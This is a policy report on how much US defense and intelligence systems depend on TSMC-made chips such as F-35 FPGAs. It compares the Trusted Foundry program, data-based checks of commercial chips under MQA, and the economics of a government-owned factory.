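# US Defense and Intelligence Dependence on Chips Made by TSMC

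## How chips made by TSMC reach US weapons and intelligence systems

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest maker of chips designed by other companies. Its customers include Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm, as well as US companies whose chips end up in fighter aircraft, satellites and government data centers. The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since 2025, depends on TSMC mostly indirectly. American companies design the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and defense contractors build them into equipment that DoD buys.

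The arrangement worries US officials because China claims Taiwan and might blockade or invade it, and because a chip from a factory that DoD does not control could contain something DoD did not ask for. Officials have tried or proposed three main responses: making sensitive chips in factories the government has vetted, checking chips from ordinary commercial factories, and bringing the most advanced production to the United States. How much any of these would help depends on which chips the military uses and where they come from, and DoD has only part of that information.

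### Foundries, nodes and kinds of chip

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. Many of its customers are "fabless", meaning they design chips but run no chip factories. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. *Securing a Silicon Pathway* (Kidd, Lee and Schneier, 2025) put the leading edge, the newest node in volume production, at 3 nm in mid-2025. TSMC's position is strongest in the newest nodes. In 2023 it made over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors*.

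Most chips in military equipment are off-the-shelf commercial products that DoD or its contractors buy as any customer would. A custom chip, or application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), does only one job for one customer, but does it fast and with little power. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, a briefing on chip security, DoD develops custom chips only when nothing on the market has the function, performance or security it needs.

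A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a compromise between a custom chip and a general-purpose processor like the one in a laptop. It is less efficient than a custom chip built for the same task but more efficient than a general-purpose processor. The chip leaves the factory as a grid of logic elements and possible connections, with no fixed job. The buyer then loads a file that sets which connections are active, in effect making the chip a new circuit. Loading a different file changes the circuit again. Kidd and colleagues call these files gateware.

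Weapons designers like FPGAs largely because they buy so few chips. Designing a 5 nm chip may cost $500 million, according to an estimate in Aviation Week. Apple shipped 225 million phones in 2022, so that would come to a little over $2 a phone. Lockheed Martin had built fewer than 1,000 F-35 fighters by 2023, so the same design cost would have added more than $500,000 to each aircraft. A custom chip on an older node would cost far less to design, but the cost would still be spread over few aircraft. With an FPGA, everyone who buys the part shares the design cost, including carmakers and telephone companies.

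FPGAs are also attractive because their function can change after delivery. A radio built around one can take on a new signal format without new hardware, which matters for an aircraft that will fly for decades. FPGAs often stay in production for five to twenty-five years, according to Kidd and colleagues, while most advanced chips go out of date quickly.

### Blockade, tampering and leaked designs

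Security engineers want chips to have confidentiality, integrity and availability. GlobalFoundries, a US chipmaker with a commercial interest in the matter because it sells vetted production to DoD, defines these as confidentiality (nobody discloses the design), integrity (the chip contains what the designer intended and nothing else) and availability (the buyer can get the chip when needed). Debates about TSMC often confuse the three, though one can fail without the others failing.

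A blockade of Taiwan would keep chips from arriving, even if the chips themselves were sound. Kidd and colleagues split the risk of losing supply into "can't make" and "won't sell". An earthquake that damages a foundry belongs to the first kind, and a government order or a manufacturer's preference for more profitable customers belongs to the second. Supply can fail in these ways without a war. Weatherington (2024) recounts in *Microelectronics* that a magnitude 7.4 earthquake stopped some Taiwanese chip production in April 2024.

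Tampering is a failure of integrity in which someone at the foundry, the packaging plant or elsewhere in the supply chain adds or alters a circuit, and the chip then does something extra or stops working at a bad moment. This can happen even when chips are plentiful. IDA, a research institute that works for DoD, also treats lost access and malicious insertion as separate dangers.

The risk to a design's confidentiality at the foundry depends heavily on the kind of chip. A foundry needs the design to make a custom chip. It makes an FPGA as a blank grid, and the contractor loads the radar or radio circuit later, in another country. A spy who wanted that circuit would do better to target the gateware that defines it than the factory.

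Supply cutoffs and tampering require different remedies. A stockpile can keep a missile production line running during a blockade, but it doesn't help if someone tampered with the chips before DoD stored them. Inspection might catch the tampering, but it can't replace chips that were never shipped.

### One chip's route into the F-35

The F-35 is the best documented case, and public records allow a reader to follow an FPGA most of the way into the aircraft.

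One route into US weapons starts with Xilinx, the San Jose, California, company that invented the FPGA, a type of programmable chip, and now belongs to the chip designer AMD. Xilinx (2021) described itself as fabless, meaning it owned no factories, and dependent on alliances with chip manufacturers. The programmable chips in the F-35 come mainly from factories in Taiwan, according to The New York Times' *Pentagon, With an Eye on China, Pushes for Help From American Tech* (2019), though these factories may not all belong to TSMC. The Diplomat's *How Taiwan Underwrites the US Defense Industrial Complex* (2021) says TSMC and its smaller Taiwanese rival UMC make most Xilinx wafers, with TSMC the main source of the advanced ones. Bean and Kuehn's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* also lists both companies among the primary foundries for the F-35. None of these sources says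 how production is split between them.

The bare chip then goes to a packaging plant, which mounts, connects and tests it. The United States has less than 5% of the world packaging market, and most of the work happens in Taiwan, China and Singapore, according to *Semiconductors and National Defense*, a 2022 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. An F-35 chip has therefore probably gone through an Asian packaging plant as well, although defense-grade parts get special rugged packages and may take a different route. Christian Rodriguez, a McKinsey consultant, told Aviation Week that he considers packaging the more worrying step for security, because the chip passes from one company's control to another's.

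Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, then buys the chips. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts for June 10, 2013* (2013) lists an order for 83,169 Xilinx FPGAs at $104.7 million, or about $1,260 each. About 55,900 were for the US services and the rest for seven allied countries. The notice gives Fort Worth, Texas, the site of Lockheed's F-35 plant, as the only place of work and does not mention Taiwan.

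Some of the F-35's FPGAs also reach Lockheed through a subcontractor. The aircraft's communication, navigation and friend-or-foe identification system relies on Xilinx parts, partly so that Lockheed can add new radio waveforms later, according to Military Aerospace's *Millions of dollars awarded for thousands of FPGAs* (2013). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Northrop Grumman builds the system and delivers it to Lockheed.

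In the last step, DoD records the purchase under the Buy American rules, which count a manufactured product as domestic if it was made in a US plant and US components account for more than a set share of its total component cost, 65% for goods delivered from 2024 to 2028. A $1,260 chip adds very little to that total. *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the federal procurement database lists the United States as the country of origin for 114 of the 115 F-35 contracts DoD had active from fiscal 2020 to 2024.

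The F-35 has already outlasted the production of some of its FPGAs. In 2018 the Navy placed a $41.5 million order with Lockheed for Xilinx and Intel parts that had reached end of life, Military Aerospace (2018) reported. Programs make such "lifetime buys" to hold enough stock for future deliveries once a part goes out of production. The order amounted to a small stockpile, though it was prompted by obsolescence rather than concern about Taiwan.

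### Other weapons, satellites and data centers

Weapons across the US arsenal use FPGAs. The Javelin anti-tank missile uses them for guidance and control, according to Kidd and colleagues, and they are common in radar, electronic warfare equipment and secure radios. Most FPGAs on the market are made at nodes between 16 and 28 nm, several generations behind the leading edge. Xilinx (2018) announced a line of defense-grade parts at 16 nm, with wider temperature limits and tougher packages than the commercial versions.

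Satellites need chips that survive radiation, and designing one from scratch for a handful of spacecraft is very expensive. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid Xilinx $20 million toward a radiation-hardened version of its Virtex-5 FPGA. An engineer at the laboratory said the chip could cut the cost of a spacecraft's electronic hardware by up to 80%, according to the U.S. Air Force's *New computer chip cuts cost and adds efficiency to space systems*. Xilinx reworked the design circuit by circuit, about a billion transistors in all, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Radiation Hardening by Design Techniques Improve Commercial FPGA*. It is harder to establish which foundry made the hardened chip.

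For data centers, the military wants the newest chips it can get. CSIS wrote in 2022 that the most advanced AI systems needed 5 to 7 nm processors, which no US factory could then make, and that the country relied on Taiwan for them. Nuclear weapons work also needs advanced processors, because the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and studies its warheads by simulation. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that runs many of those simulations, uses AMD processors that TSMC makes at 5 and 6 nm.

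Which chips US intelligence agencies buy today, in what quantity and at which nodes, is not public. If the agencies run modern AI models on modern processors, they almost certainly use TSMC's chips, given its market share, but this is an inference and not a documented purchase. HotHardware's *TSMC Under U.S. Pressure As Chip Supplier For Lockheed F-35 Lightning II*, written while Washington was pressing TSMC to move military production, mentions chips that TSMC made for American clients for classified military purposes, but does not identify them. The National Security Agency opened its own chip plant, the Special Processing Laboratory, in 1990 and had the American firm National Semiconductor run it, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980–2025* (2025).

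### What can be measured

DoD has over 200,000 suppliers and no database that traces their parts back to a factory. GAO concluded in July 2025 that DoD cannot identify the origin of all the microelectronics in the goods it buys. The procurement database has fields for place of manufacture and country of origin, but both describe the finished product. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, DoD bought $1.3 billion of microcircuits as separate items, and the database records nearly 100% of that spending as American.

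Part of this is probably accurate. Over $400 million of the $1.3 billion spent over five years went to DoD-accredited suppliers for circuits made with domestic foundry processes. But the total is small for a military of this size. The world market for aerospace and defense chips was worth about $6.3 billion in 2021 alone, according to an estimate quoted by Aviation Week. Most of the chips DoD uses arrive inside other products, as the F-35's do, and never appear in the database as chips.

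DoD itself estimates that 88% of microelectronics production, and 98% of assembly, packaging and testing, takes place overseas, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and China. These percentages are not the foreign share of the military's chips, because they cover all microelectronics, including those in phones, cars and kitchen appliances. DoD's purchases may differ considerably, since they contain more old and specialized parts. Still, the percentages show that a random off-the-shelf chip is likely to have come from abroad, which makes the nearly 100% American record hard to take at face value.

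The most serious attempt to improve supplier tracing has been on the F-35. In 2020 DoD began a mapping effort called SCREEn, which first covered the aircraft's microelectronics and propulsion and later all of its roughly 40,000 parts. By April 2025 it had identified the country of origin for the first two tiers of suppliers on 30,000 of those parts. The lower tiers were still mostly unmapped, and officials told GAO that they had country-of-origin information for less than 10% of all suppliers of components and raw materials. A foundry in Taiwan would usually be in those lower tiers if it sold to a chip designer that supplied an avionics firm.

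Contractors have little reason to tell DoD where their parts come from. Their contracts do not require it, and disclosing a problem can cost them money. When Lockheed disclosed Chinese magnets in the F-35, production and DoD's payments stopped for months. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys parts for the services, asked 63 suppliers for supply-chain data; 22 refused or did not answer, and only five had given complete responses when GAO reported. Incomplete data can also mislead. DoD's data on the MQ-9 Reaper drone showed suppliers mostly in the United States, with some in Europe, but a separate, deeper study found Chinese firms further down the supply chain. GAO recommended that DoD test contract terms that require country-of-origin data, and DoD agreed. Some officials believe suppliers already have this information in their inventory systems, while others expect the requirement to raise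 costs substantially.

As of 2021, US-based trusted foundries, the factories that DoD's accreditation program covers, made about 2% of the devices in military systems, according to CSIS, which does not explain the count. The share is low partly because of DoD's rules. According to a 2017 briefing published by NDIA, a defense industry association, DoD policy required an accredited supplier for custom chips in certain systems but not for FPGAs or other off-the-shelf products. The other 98% includes everything from ordinary commercial factories in the United States, so it does not measure dependence on Taiwan. Breaking Defense's *DoD Seeks $2.3B to Bolster Chip Making* (2021) reported that overseas foundries, chiefly TSMC and Samsung, make most chips for DoD applications. That may well be right, but given what GAO found four years later, it is hard to see how anyone could have counted.

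### How many weapons need chips that only TSMC makes?

Without a count, experts disagree about the size of the problem. Those who think it is severe point to FPGAs and AI processors. Chris Miller, the economic historian who wrote *Chip War*, told Aviation Week that certain advanced FPGAs in wide military use are made only by TSMC in Taiwan. CSIS puts more weight on AI. It argues that future wars will depend on machines that make decisions faster than people can, and that these machines need cutting-edge processors, for which older chips are no substitute. It cites an estimate that an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as an ordinary processor has an advantage equal to 26 years of normal improvement in ordinary processors. This argument applies more to the forces the United States is building than to those it already has.

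The weapons in service today mostly run on older technology. Weatherington, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, argues that DoD is most vulnerable in older chips, because most of what it needs to keep its forces ready is commodity parts. A typical guidance computer or military radio has a narrow job and doesn't need a processor as advanced as a new smartphone's. Bean and Kuehn note that some important weapons contain chips older than those in an 8-bit Nintendo console, and cite the Tomahawk cruise missile and the F-16 as systems that rely on old designs. Miller says that US factories can build most of the chips in defense systems. The Diplomat reported in 2021 that American contractors had kept much of the critical production of gallium-based chips, which are used in radars and jammers, in the United States.

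Weatherington sees the Taiwan problem as extending beyond a few exotic systems. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a satellite-guided one, contains nothing cutting-edge, but a disruption in the Pacific would still affect much of its supply chain. Many factories could in principle make older chips, but only if companies are willing to produce them. In *The Endless Chip War*, Kumar (2026) expects TSMC and Samsung to leave the older nodes within two to three years because advanced chips earn more. Singapore and others may take over that production. Kumar adds that newer chips may be unable to replace older ones in some defense uses, because the older ones withstand harsh conditions better.

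The two camps are partly counting different things. A missile might contain forty ordinary chips made in several countries and one FPGA made only by TSMC. Measured by number of chips, it would hardly depend on Taiwan, but nobody could finish it without the FPGA. Losing TSMC's supply could therefore stall many production lines even if TSMC makes a small share of the chips across the arsenal.

The distinction between "old" and "advanced" chips is also a poor guide to how easily FPGAs can be replaced. At 16 to 28 nm, they are well behind the leading edge, and TSMC is not the only company with factories at those nodes; Kidd and colleagues name GlobalFoundries as another FPGA manufacturer. But switching foundries would take too long during a blockade, because the designer has to adapt the chip to the new factory's process and test it again, and the weapons program then has to approve the part.

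A parts list for each major weapon that named the factory where each chip was made would resolve much of this uncertainty. Weatherington wrote in 2024 that DoD did not understand how a disruption would affect individual weapons and components. The lower tiers of the F-35 map are blank, which suggests that DoD still did not understand this a year later.

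## The case for government-vetted factories: the Trusted Foundry program and its limits

The oldest of the three responses is to have sensitive chips made in American factories that the government has vetted. DoD has done this since 2004 through the Trusted Foundry program. The program covers custom chips, and the case for it is strongest when a chip's design is classified.

### Why secret designs go to cleared factories

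A foundry needs a custom chip's design file to make the chip. In an ordinary commercial plant, that file could leak at every stage of manufacture, according to NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a paper by a working group drawn mostly from contractors and chipmakers. Whoever took the file could copy the circuit, look for ways to defeat the weapon that uses the chip, or alter the design and put it back into production.

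A trusted foundry tries to prevent design leaks, which no later inspection can undo, by controlling who handles the design. Its staff and site have security clearances, and the company documents who has custody of the design and the wafers at each step. Internal and external auditors check these arrangements, as NDIA (2024) noted in a presentation on trusted suppliers. Even the 2017 working group, which was looking for ways to use commercial factories, concluded that a chip whose logic must stay secret has to be made in an accredited factory.

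It is less clear how many chips need that much secrecy. The working group noted that developers of complex new systems were moving sensitive algorithms out of the circuits and into software, which the foundry never needs to see. But some custom chips and many older designs still have secret algorithms built into their circuits.

### How an order moves through the program

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the DoD body that runs the program, accredits suppliers for each step in making a chip, including design, masks (the patterned plates that factories use to print circuits onto silicon), fabrication, packaging and testing. By October 2015, DMEA had accredited 72 suppliers, 22 of them foundries, according to *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015), the record of a House Armed Services Committee hearing that month. The highest level, Category 1A, essentially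 requires a site cleared for secret work, which rules out most foreign factories. Suppliers have to renew their accreditation. DMEA's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), a certificate issued to BAE Systems, ran for two years.

Weapons programs can reach the main foundry, GlobalFoundries, through DMEA's Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO), which pools their orders and deals with the company on their behalf. TAPO's *Foundry Flow* sets out the steps. The designer first receives files describing what the factory's process can make, along with ready-made circuit blocks that TAPO has acquired. The designer then completes the chip with standard industry software and hands over the layout. For a prototype, the foundry typically returns bare silicon without testing whether it works.

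A set of masks costs the same whether the customer wants twenty chips or twenty thousand. TAPO therefore offers shared wafers, on which several designs sit side by side. If ten designs share a wafer equally, each customer pays about a tenth of the mask cost but also gets fewer chips, so the price per chip can be high. DoD told the committee that a chip measuring 3 by 4 mm could cost less than $290 in a dedicated prototype run on one process, and more than $3,300 on a shared wafer at an advanced node. Twenty chips at the higher price cost about $66,000, still far less than a set of advanced masks.

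### When DoD requires a trusted supplier

The main rule is DoD Instruction 5200.44, which was issued in 2012 and reissued in 2024 as *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks*. It applies to national security systems, to other systems where a security failure would do great harm, and to any that officials judge critical to military or intelligence missions. A chip for one of these systems must come from a DMEA-accredited supplier if it is custom-made or tailored to a military use. When no such supplier is available, the head of the military department or agency can approve another source after weighing the risks.

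Approval can be slow. The developers of a new military GPS receiver needed a more advanced process than any accredited foundry then offered, and the Pentagon at first denied their requests for relief from the rule. They waited more than two years for access to the technology, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports, based on the findings of a 27-member panel that the Air Force's chief scientist assembled. NDIA's working group had warned in 2017 that a lack of advanced trusted foundries would make waivers increasingly frequent.

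DoD has since widened the options. Its *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) lists two alternatives to accredited suppliers: evidence that a chip's risks are under control, and other risk-based methods that a department or agency head approves. The older rule still requires officials to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when they can.

### Two decades of reliance on one supplier

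DoD started the program in 2004 with an annual contract that gave the whole government access to IBM's leading-edge chips, according to GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015). DMEA later accredited other companies, but none could replace IBM. In August 2014 there were 63 of these companies, 15 of which had factories, and none could make chips below 90 nm.

IBM was losing money on chips. Andre Gudger, a DoD official, told the House Armed Services Committee that the company expected to lose $750 million a year by staying in the business. The government was spending about $65 million a year on trusted services, less than a tenth of that. In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its factories to GlobalFoundries, owned by an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them, and the two companies completed the transfer in July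 2015.

At the hearing that October, the subcommittee's chair, Vicky Hartzler, spoke of "potentially alarming vulnerabilities". The contract with IBM had covered only one year, with ten one-year options. Kristen Baldwin, another DoD official, told members that IBM had been the only bidder and would not agree to a longer term. A survey had found 139 programs using the foundry, 120 of which needed trusted production. DoD officials testified that losing the foundry would cost more than $1 billion, but later written answers put the cost at hundreds of millions. Marie Mak of GAO doubted that DoD had secured access for even the next year.

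The Trusted Foundry program kept its supply of chips through a foreign takeover of its most important factories, which counts in its favor. GlobalFoundries took over IBM's contract through a US subsidiary, DMEA gave the plants interim accreditation, and a unit of IBM stayed on to oversee security. DoD also asked its services and agencies to budget for lifetime buys of chips whose supply was at risk.

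But DoD now depended on GlobalFoundries' business plans, as it had once depended on IBM's. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process. Bean and Kuehn attribute the decision to the company's preference for high-volume production at less advanced nodes. DoD could do little to change the decision because, by its own estimate, it accounted for less than 1% of the chip market.

DoD stayed with the company anyway. In September 2023 it signed a ten-year contract with a ceiling of $3.1 billion, the third such contract in a row, as GlobalFoundries (2023) announced. The ceiling averages $310 million a year, but DoD is not bound to spend that much, and the initial award was $17.3 million.

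DMEA has since looked for other suppliers. *DMEA Issues Solicitation $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract* (Jamison, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the agency was inviting bids for contracts worth up to $500 million in total, open to companies with US foundries already qualified for production. Awarding contracts to several companies would make DoD less dependent on one supplier, but would not by itself bring newer technology.

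### Nothing newer than 12 nm

DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process on March 31, 2023, and that May the company announced that its plant in Malta, New York, had Category 1A status (GlobalFoundries, 2023). The company had been selling 12 nm chips commercially since 2018, and TSMC had already reached 3 nm. Coleman's panel found that DoD had no plan to accredit any process more advanced than 12 nm.

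In late 2026, 12 nm still appears to be the most advanced process available from a DMEA-accredited foundry. GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field*, a recent survey of the company's defense technology, lists nothing more advanced than "1X FinFET", a label for its 12 and 14 nm processes. Intel (2026) reported in July that it had finished defense prototypes on its much newer 18A process, but did not mention DMEA accreditation.

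The program has stopped there partly because of who makes newer chips. TSMC and Samsung are foreign companies, and a requirement for cleared sites and staff is hard for them to meet. The panel also judged that security built around cleared people is a poor fit for leading-edge plants, which are highly automated. But the obstacle may be smaller than it looks. In the panel's view, protecting a classified design in a commercial plant depends on how data is handled and does not require a separate production line. Estimates of the cost ran from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel found none of them credible without more analysis. Until somebody does that analysis, it is hard to tell whether DoD has reached a technical limit or hasn't found a company willing to do the work at a price DoD will pay.

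Chips made at 12 nm are more than enough for many weapons, since much of the arsenal runs on far older ones. The limit matters more for systems that must process a lot of data quickly or with little power. DoD told Congress in 2015 that radars, electronic warfare equipment and drones would benefit from newer nodes. AI processors need newer nodes more than any of these systems do.

### Off-the-shelf chips and the risk of tampering

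Most of the chips DoD uses do not go through the program, because the rule does not cover off-the-shelf products. A participant in a National Academies workshop pointed out that this leaves out most microelectronics, even in mission-critical systems (*Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components*, 2016). For example, the F-35 can carry FPGAs from Taiwan without a waiver.

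The cost of designing custom chips leads weapons designers to use FPGAs instead, which moves still more work outside the program. A rule that covers only custom chips therefore protects less as they become more expensive to design.

Tampering is a problem even for chips that go through a trusted foundry. DMEA promises protection against both disclosure and tampering in *Trusted Supplier Program*, its description of its work. Coleman's panel found the program much better at preventing disclosure. To prevent tampering, the program relies on normal commercial practice and does not verify that this has worked. Security clearances make sabotage by employees less likely, but they are not evidence that a chip is unaltered.

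The program keeps chip designs secret, which protects better against a kill switch, a hidden circuit that disables the chip on command, than against cruder sabotage. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer, told the House committee in 2015 that an attacker would need a lot of information about a chip to hide a kill switch in it. But someone who only wanted a part to fail now and then might need to damage just one transistor, and could do it without understanding the design.

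### Other trusted foundries

Several other accredited companies make chips in the United States, though on older or more specialized technology. SkyWater, based in Minnesota, makes chips at 90 and 130 nm. Its plant there gained Category 1A status in 2010 and again in 2017, when SkyWater was founded to take over the business. DMEA later accredited the company's packaging operation in Florida, according to Defense and Munitions. IonQ, an American quantum-computing company, acquired SkyWater in July 2026. The foundry remains American-owned, but DoD again has to rely on a new owner's interest in a small military business.

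The plant in East Fishkill, New York, has changed hands more often. IBM passed it to GlobalFoundries, which sold it to the American chipmaker onsemi. I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024) reported that DMEA accredited the plant under onsemi at Category 1A in October 2024. The plant specializes in power chips, which control the flow of electricity. These suppliers help keep older systems running, but none could take over GlobalFoundries' 12 nm work.

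### Why DoD cannot keep a leading-edge plant of its own

Even if commercial owners are unreliable, DoD buys far too few chips to justify its own leading-edge factory. GAO counted $1.3 billion of separate microcircuit purchases over five years, or $260 million a year. Building and equipping a leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars. At $20 billion, that would equal 77 years of DoD's purchases, before paying for staff, materials or power. Even the Malta plant, which is well behind the leading edge, has cost more than $16 billion since 2011, according to GlobalFoundries, or about 62 years of DoD's direct purchases.

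DoD also could not keep the plant busy. A plant that finished 20,000 wafers a month and got 100 good chips from each could fill Lockheed's 2013 order for 83,169 F-35 FPGAs in little more than a day. Baldwin told the committee that a leading-edge foundry runs around the clock and needs a certain volume of production to get enough usable chips. It would also need billions of dollars of new investment every couple of years to keep up with the technology.

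Worldwide chip sales were $526.8 billion in 2023, and estimates of the defense and aerospace share range from $6.84 billion to $25 billion, according to Bean and Kuehn. That is 1.3% to 4.7% of the total, and DoD's share must be smaller because other countries' armed forces also buy chips.

The figure of $260 million a year understates DoD's chip use, since most of its chips arrive inside finished products. It also leaves out classified contracts, which do not appear in the public procurement database, and processors in data centers that DoD rents. If real demand were ten times higher, about eight years of spending would equal the cost of a $20 billion plant. But a leading-edge plant would serve only part of that demand, which includes memory, radio chips, power chips and decades-old designs. Coleman's panel concluded that no single factory could make everything DoD needs.

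A government plant for older chips would cost much less. In 2015 DoD estimated that setting up a US foundry for 45 to 65 nm chips would cost $500 million to $2 billion, or roughly two to eight years of its current direct purchases. DMEA was already expanding its own ability to make custom chips. A foundry of this kind could help keep old weapons in service, but it could not make the 16 nm FPGAs or the AI processors that DoD now gets from TSMC.

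## The case for checking chips made in commercial factories

DoD cannot afford a leading-edge factory, and its accredited suppliers make nothing more advanced than 12 nm chips. It could still buy custom chips from the best commercial foundries and check them on delivery. The foundries' staff would not need security clearances, and their owners could be foreign. Coleman's 2023 panel named Taiwan, Japan and Europe as places where DoD could buy chips this way.

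The panel described the Trusted Foundry program as relying on trust in people, and checking as relying on trust in data. Commercial foundries already collect a lot of data, because small errors can ruin whole batches of chips. They also have good reason to guard their customers' designs. TSMC makes chips for competing companies and would lose their business if designs leaked. The panel thought an attacker would find almost any other target easier than a leading-edge factory.

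DoD's method for checking chips is Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance (MQA). In May 2020 a senior DoD official said that buying custom chips through trusted suppliers had failed and that DoD needed a method based on evidence, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). DoD began moving to MQA that July.

### How tampering might show up in the records

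A weapons program first decides how much assurance a chip needs. The National Security Agency (NSA) defines three levels in its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, based on how badly the whole system's failure would hurt the country and how much the system relies on the chip. Reviewers then compare the evidence on each known threat with the criteria for that level (Rink, 2022, *DoD Microelectronics Policy, Standards and Guidance*). Most of the evidence consists of records that designers and foundries keep anyway.

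During design, the contractor hands over the circuit's code and test results, along with the output of the design software. It also lists the ready-made circuit blocks it licensed from other companies, since any of them could contain something hidden. Reviewers can compare this list with the chip's floorplan, a map of where each block sits, and someone has to explain any block that is on the floorplan but not on the list.

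During manufacture, reviewers look at timing, process measurements and wafer counts. If DoD's wafers wait two days between steps that are normally six hours apart, a machine may have broken down, or someone may have used the delay to tamper with them. Process measurements that differ from those for other batches may mean the foundry treated DoD's batch differently. If DoD ordered 50 wafers but the foundry started 60, the foundry should be able to show that it scrapped the other ten. Otherwise, someone may have used them to make unauthorized copies of the chip.

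None of these signs proves tampering. The people who ran DoD's main trial of MQA concluded that the program office should use the data to judge how much risk remains, rather than to give a pass or a fail. For the most sensitive chips, a DoD laboratory could also physically examine finished parts.

The foundry itself supplies the production records, so the checks are probably better at catching a dishonest employee than a foundry acting against its customer. One employee would struggle to falsify all the records consistently, but the company, or a government that controlled it, might be able to.

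### The GPS receiver chip

DoD worked out much of this method while trying to buy a chip for military GPS receivers. Ordinary GPS signals are easy to jam or imitate, so the military uses M-code, a more powerful, encrypted signal. The new receivers also had to be small and use little power, requirements that the accredited foundries' processes couldn't meet.

To keep secrets out of the factory, the developers left the specifically military features out of the design the foundry would see, to be added after manufacture. The State Department agreed that the chip, as it left the factory, did not fall under US arms-export rules, so the program could use commercial plants that could not comply with those rules. The program also developed its own protections against tampering, which overlapped by more than 80% with DoD's later draft guidance for the lowest level of MQA.

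Verifying the design was harder. The contractors had to share all their design data with DoD's laboratories, but their licenses for other companies' circuit blocks restricted what they could share. The files lacked important blocks, which limited the laboratories' ability to rebuild the design and verify it independently.

Neither Coleman's panel nor the National Academies identify the foundry or the node. The National Academies narrow the choice to two US suppliers, GlobalFoundries and Intel. The panel mentions in a footnote to its account of the chip that GlobalFoundries' 14 nm process became available for export-controlled work in 2020. This suggests which generation of technology the program needed but does not prove it.

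BAE Systems, one of the contractors, received a $247 million contract from the US Space Force in 2020, and its chip had passed a critical design review by January 2024 (BAE Systems, 2024). In October 2024, a receiver built around the chip tracked the M-code signal, according to BAE Systems' *Successful demonstration of next-generation M-Code Increment 2 Global Navigation Satellite System* (2024).

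The working receiver is good evidence that commercial technology can meet a demanding military need. But a chip with a hidden circuit could track the signal just as well, so the receiver is weak evidence that no one tampered with the chip. If the foundry was GlobalFoundries or Intel, the program also did not test whether DoD could safely buy such a chip from Taiwan.

### What the Air Force panel found

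In July 2022 a congressional committee cited the GPS chip as a reason to believe checking could work, and worried that DoD was setting an impossible standard. DoD had told its inspector general that it could not plan a move to MQA until the method had proved at least as protective as the Trusted Foundry program. The committee directed the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to review the effort and set out the threats against which DoD should judge any security method.

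Coleman's 27 experts came from government, universities, defense contractors and the chip industry. They included NSA's head of hardware reverse engineering and employees of Intel and Microsoft. Microsoft was running the main MQA trial and Intel was making chips for it, so both companies stood to gain from a favorable verdict. The findings, published in August 2023, still included several criticisms of MQA.

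The panel rated the risk at each stage of a custom chip's life, taking existing safeguards into account:

| Stage | Risk of tampering | Risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the program |
| Verification of the design | Medium to high | Depends on the program |
| Making the masks | Medium to low | Low |
| Making the wafers | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
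| Testing finished chips | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration and programming | High | Depends on the program |

The panel thought it would be extremely difficult to alter a leading-edge chip during fabrication without anyone noticing. Yet DoD had put most of its effort into securing fabrication, where it has little influence, and much less into the riskier stages that it can influence more. The ratings suggest that, for a chip from TSMC, DoD should worry more about who designed and packaged it than about the factory in Taiwan.

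These ratings are expert judgments, not results of attempted attacks. The panel focused on digital custom chips made with advanced processes, so its confidence in the factory may not extend to older plants. Those plants have little automation and produce less useful data, and the panel expected MQA to add little there.

The panel called the word "quantifiable" in MQA's name a mistake. It concluded that nobody can measure assurance, although experts can evaluate it by weighing evidence.

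It also found that MQA was still a prototype. The main trial, Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), used three chips designed by BAE Systems and Raytheon. Intel made two on its Intel 16 process, and GlobalFoundries made the third at 12 nm. Both foundries delivered the data DoD asked for, nearly all of which they already collected. The trial found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities, which suggests that the checks can find real problems.

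But RAMP tested only the lowest level of assurance. It left out packaging, one of the stages the panel considered most dangerous, and the review of the manufacturing data was unfinished when the panel reported. According to DoD's figures, the equivalent of fewer than four full-time people worked on its pilot programs, and government employees accounted for less than one of those positions. MQA also did not cover off-the-shelf chips other than FPGAs, so neither it nor the Trusted Foundry program covered most of the chips DoD uses.

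The panel wanted DoD to use MQA and the Trusted Foundry program together. MQA cannot satisfy rules that limit access to a design by nationality or security clearance, and the Trusted Foundry program does not verify that chips are unaltered. A weapons program with a classified design would need both, while one with an ordinary design might need only MQA.

### "Trusted" or most advanced

The National Academies made a broader case for commercial foundries in 2024. They argued that as long as foreign companies lead in manufacturing, no chip can be both the most advanced and "trusted" in DoD's sense.

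The National Academies concluded that DoD should accept more security risk than it has in the past and find ways to reduce that risk, because using older chips is also a military risk. Newer chips do more computing with less energy, which matters for drones and guided munitions. The National Academies advised DoD to become a "fast follower". DoD would let commercial companies develop each new generation of chips, then be the first military in the world to field systems that use it.

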